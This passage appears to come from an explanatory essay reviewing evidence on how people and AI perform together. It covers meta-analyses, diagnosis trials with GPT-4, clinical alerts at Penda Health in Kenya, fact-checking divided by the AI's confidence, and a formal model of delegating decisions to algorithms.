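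People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. Combining people and machines worked significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but only 34 results came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance. A plausible reason for the difference is that writing a document mixes parts that need a person's knowledge with routine parts a machine can fill in, so the work divides naturally. In the decision tasks, the person and the machine usually both did the whole job. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the machine separate sub-tasks in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss or a gain.

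Most of the AI in these experiments was older and narrower than today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the evidence with experiments on generative AI. AI agents searched for the experiments, read them and extracted the data, and they will keep adding new ones. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The encouraging result, that pairs do well when the person alone outperforms the AI alone, applies to fewer tasks as models improve.

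Again, people with generative AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. It is lower than the 2024 figure, but the intervals overlap and the experiments are almost entirely different, so it does not show that teamwork is getting worse. Experiments in which people and AI divided the labour had better results on both measures, but this is only a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

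The update also lags behind current models, because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of which test models that companies have since replaced. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage.

### Doctors with a chatbot and doctors with a workflow

Two trials of diagnosis used the same cases and scoring but organised the work differently. In the first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then a leading language model, through OpenAI's ordinary chatbot. For each case the doctors proposed three diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested next steps.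 The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

Doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 may have helped a little but probably not much. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Doctors who copied its answers would have outscored most of their colleagues, provided they had prompted it as well as the researchers did.

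Nobody knows why the doctors gained so little. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompting and doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The 92 per cent overstates how well GPT-4 could replace a doctor, because other doctors had already interviewed and examined the patients and written up what mattered.

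Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran the second trial a year later, with 70 other doctors and a version of GPT-4 that had special instructions. The work went through these steps:

1. A researcher showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into the chatbot.
2. The AI gave its own diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and next steps.
3. It compared its assessment with the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both.
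4. The doctor could question it, and then gave final answers.

One group of doctors saw the AI's opinion first and could skip the comparison in the third step. The other group answered alone, scoring 75 per cent, and then consulted the AI. Average scores were 85 per cent with the AI first and 82 per cent with the AI second, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored between 87 and 90 per cent, depending on the calculation, so doctors using the new workflow came close to its score but did not exceed it.

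No group in the second trial used the ordinary chatbot, so crediting the workflow with raising the gain from 2 points to between 7 and 10 depends on comparing two trials held a year apart. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 in the meantime, but a stronger model is not a very convincing explanation for the larger gain, because the AI's own score was about the same in both trials. The doctors differed more. In the second trial, 27 of the 70 already used such tools every week, compared with 3 of the 25 who had access to GPT-4 in the first. The demonstration may also have mattered, since a doctor who pastes in the whole case gives the AI far more information than one who types a short question.

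Another trial from the same period as the first suggests the workflow may be less necessary. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients. Those with ordinary access to GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, even though they had no set workflow to follow.

The second trial's workflow also had a fault. When the AI went second, it received the doctor's answers along with the case and was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. Even so, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. An AI that repeats the doctor's ideas is less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes. The obvious remedy is to withhold the doctor's answers until the AI has finished, as the German screening programme does with its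 two readers.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by Penda and OpenAI, describes AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' notes for mistakes. The tool used GPT-4o throughout the study, but the way staff worked with it changed.

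An earlier version ran when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. The new version ran automatically whenever they finished a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, but they still made every decision. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell meant advice that the clinician could ignore, and a red alert interrupted the work until the clinician acknowledged it.

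Many of the design problems concerned timing. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way. Penda also prioritized speed over a slower model's better reasoning, and rewrote the software until replies took under three seconds on average. It relaxed the rules so that missing details in a patient's history triggered fewer red alerts, because clinicians would have learned to ignore the alerts if there were too many.

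From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics had the tool. For the other half, the tool ran without showing its alerts, so Penda could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which group the clinician was in.

In the first month, clinicians left the problem behind at least one red alert uncorrected in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about the same share as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, found most of them sound, and began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and its limits. Managers told each clinician how often they left alerts red and how they compared with others. They also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because an alert about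 a prescription is useless once the patient has collected the drugs. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20 per cent in the group with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent in the other group.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
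| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The later figures amount to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The model was the same in both periods, so the improvement is among the best evidence that process matters. The evidence is not conclusive, because Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, and clinicians were still getting used to it. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap for every type of error, so part of the improvement could be due to chance.

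Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who could see the alerts, and hardly changed among the rest. But the extra care made visits longer. Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* reports a median visit of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

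A more serious doubt is whether the AI helped patients recover. Eight days later, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors had rated written records, and a tool that prompts for missing details will improve the records even where the care stays the same.

A trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed almost immediately, with patients' health as its main outcome. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and again randomly assigned the clinicians. Treatment failure meant that, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with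 the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, with an uncertainty interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported this as a 23 per cent decrease that was not statistically significant. It did not mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the station that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers had designed theirs to detect a halving of failures, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice.

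A panel of Kenyan doctors did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely sound in 92 per cent of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent, and the panel thought most of the clinicians' responses were unjustified. The trial added no incentives for using the tool because the researchers wanted to see its effect in routine care. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that good advice needs active support from managers. But the trial didn't measure the effect of coaching, because no group received extra coaching and some clinicians had probably had it a few weeks earlier.

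### Dividing fact-checks by the AI's confidence

The experiment closest to the opening arithmetic comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict.

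The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time. Individual people, recruited online and without special training in fact-checking, were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among several of them raised this to 80.6. But in the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time and the majority vote 71.3 per cent. Giving people those sentences meets the condition:

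- 87.7% + 280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%

People had to read only about 15 per cent of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold partly because it worked best on this data, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences. Still, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

They then tested whether the AI could help people with those 280 sentences, even though it was worse at them. Separate groups saw different parts of its work. Individuals without help were right 69.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy clearly improved, to 73.3 per cent, only when people saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict.

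Splitting the cases by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why. People who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were correct 86 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Those who saw only the evidence improved from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI was right, and did no worse when it was wrong. They had something to check and had to reach the verdict themselves. Having two copies of the AI argue for opposite verdicts neither misled people nor helped them.

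Citations can make people more likely to accept a model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered clinical questions with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, doctors who had been wrong accepted a correct answer 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without one. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent. The cited answers may have differed from the others in other ways, but the drop is large enough to worry designers who see citations as a safeguard.

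When people saw the evidence and decided by majority vote, they were right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 sentences, which brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3 per cent. Some of that gain may come from practice, because Jain and colleagues compared these ratings with unaided ones from the first round, and many of the people had rated more sentences since. In a later round, unaided individuals reached 82.7 per cent on the whole set, up from 75.1. By then, showing them the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full work with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the sentences by confidence still worked, with 90.3 per cent accuracy. Assistance can therefore become outdated as people improve, just as ZackS's methods became outdated as engines improved.

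Two newer studies suggest that fact-checking was a favourable case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the same kind of division with more than 420 people on a wider range of tasks, and gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9 per cent of the items, so a perfect division could have gained only 8.9 points. The actual division gained about a twentieth of that, because confidence was a poor guide to which items people should handle. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also found that its methods could not reliably identify where human judgement was better. When people had help from a model, their mistakes became more like the model's, which leaves less to gain from combining the two.

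### Why the best division is hard to find

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the best division of work can be very difficult even for a designer with perfect information about the work, the person and the machine. A delegate is a machine that makes a decision without the person reviewing it. In the paper's model, the person and the machine each see part of the situation. The person decides whether to delegate based on what they can see. If they delegate, the machine chooses an action, and otherwise the person does.

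One of their examples is a shopping agent that decides the highest price worth paying. The user knows what kind of purchase it is, and the agent knows the state of the market. The table applies their numerical example to this case, with four kinds of purchase and four market conditions, all equally likely. A price of 0 means not buying. The error is the average squared difference from the right price.

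| Purchase | Right price in each market condition | User's error | Standard agent's error | Redesigned agent's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 0, 40, 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| B | 0, 8, 40, 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| C | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| D | 8, 0, 40, 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Average when working alone | | 204 | 202 | 268 |
| Average when the user keeps C and delegates the rest | | | 54.5 | 5.3 |

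The user cannot see the market, so their best option is to offer the average right price for each kind of purchase, which is perfect for C and poor for the others. The standard agent cannot see the kind of purchase, so it offers the average right price for each market condition. A sensible user handles C themselves and delegates the rest, which reduces the error from about 200 to 54.5.

But the standard agent's prices still include an allowance for C, which it never has to handle. The redesigned agent averages over only A, B and D. It does worse on its own, with an error of 268, but is a far better teammate. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large, so a company that picks the agent with the best solo score may pick a very bad partner.

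The best division is hard to find because the choices affect one another. Giving the agent one more kind of purchase changes its best price in every market condition, which can change whether it should handle the others. Four kinds of purchase allow 16 divisions, few enough to check one by one, but 30 kinds allow more than a billion. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast exact method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

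A fast method for finding the best agent exists if the person or the machine sees only a few features, or if the right action is the sum of one part that depends on what the person sees and another that depends on what the machine sees. A designer can also release an agent, watch where people use it, redesign it for those cases and repeat. In the example, one round of this finds the best agent. In general, the process can get stuck at a division of work that no single step improves, though it often did well in simulations.

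Designers have a harder job in practice than in the model. Users in the model know whether they or the machine will do better on each kind of case, which the people in the fake-review experiment evidently did not. Users in the model also don't change with practice, although the fact-checkers did.

### Whether process outweighs ability

A fair test would give the same people two processes and two models, in all four combinations, and compare the effect of changing the process with the effect of changing the model. None of these studies did that. The table shows what they measured.

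| Arrangement | Model | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with an ordinary chatbot | GPT-4, late 2023 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis with a workflow, AI second | Customised GPT-4, a year later | 75% | 87–90% | 82% |
| Diagnosis with a workflow, AI first | Customised GPT-4, a year later | 75% | 87–90% | 85% |
| Fact-checks divided by confidence | Specially trained fact-checker | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
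| The same, with evidence shown | Specially trained fact-checker | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% |

In diagnosis, process considerably affected how much doctors gained from the AI, if the two trials are comparable. Doctors approached the AI's own performance, but no arrangement exceeded it. Complementarity appeared only in the fact-checking study, where the gain of 1.6 to 3.6 points was smaller than the 7-point gap between the AI and a majority vote of people. These results don't support the strong form of Kasparov's formula, in which a better process lets a weaker partner overtake a stronger one.

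The Kenyan results support the claim that people need a good process to benefit from a capable model. OpenAI went further in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), saying that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor." The study could not show this because it tested only one model. OpenAI also paid for the study and sells the model. Its own list of reasons for the success begins with a capable model. If the tool's red alerts had usually been wrong and managers had coached people to obey them, the tool would have done harm.

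The comparison that matters depends on whether the machine may work alone. Where the law or the nature of the job requires a person to decide, as in Penda's clinics, the useful comparison is between the person with the AI and the person alone, and process clearly affects the result. Where the machine may decide alone, the pair has to do better than the machine, and a new model can suddenly remove the benefit of a good division of work. Suppose the machine in the opening example improves until it is right in 98.75 per cent of the cases it is sure of and 80 per cent of the rest. Alone it now scores 95 per cent, more than the 93 per cent that the best division achieved before. The person is still right in 80 per cent of the unsure cases, so handing them over no longer improves accuracy.
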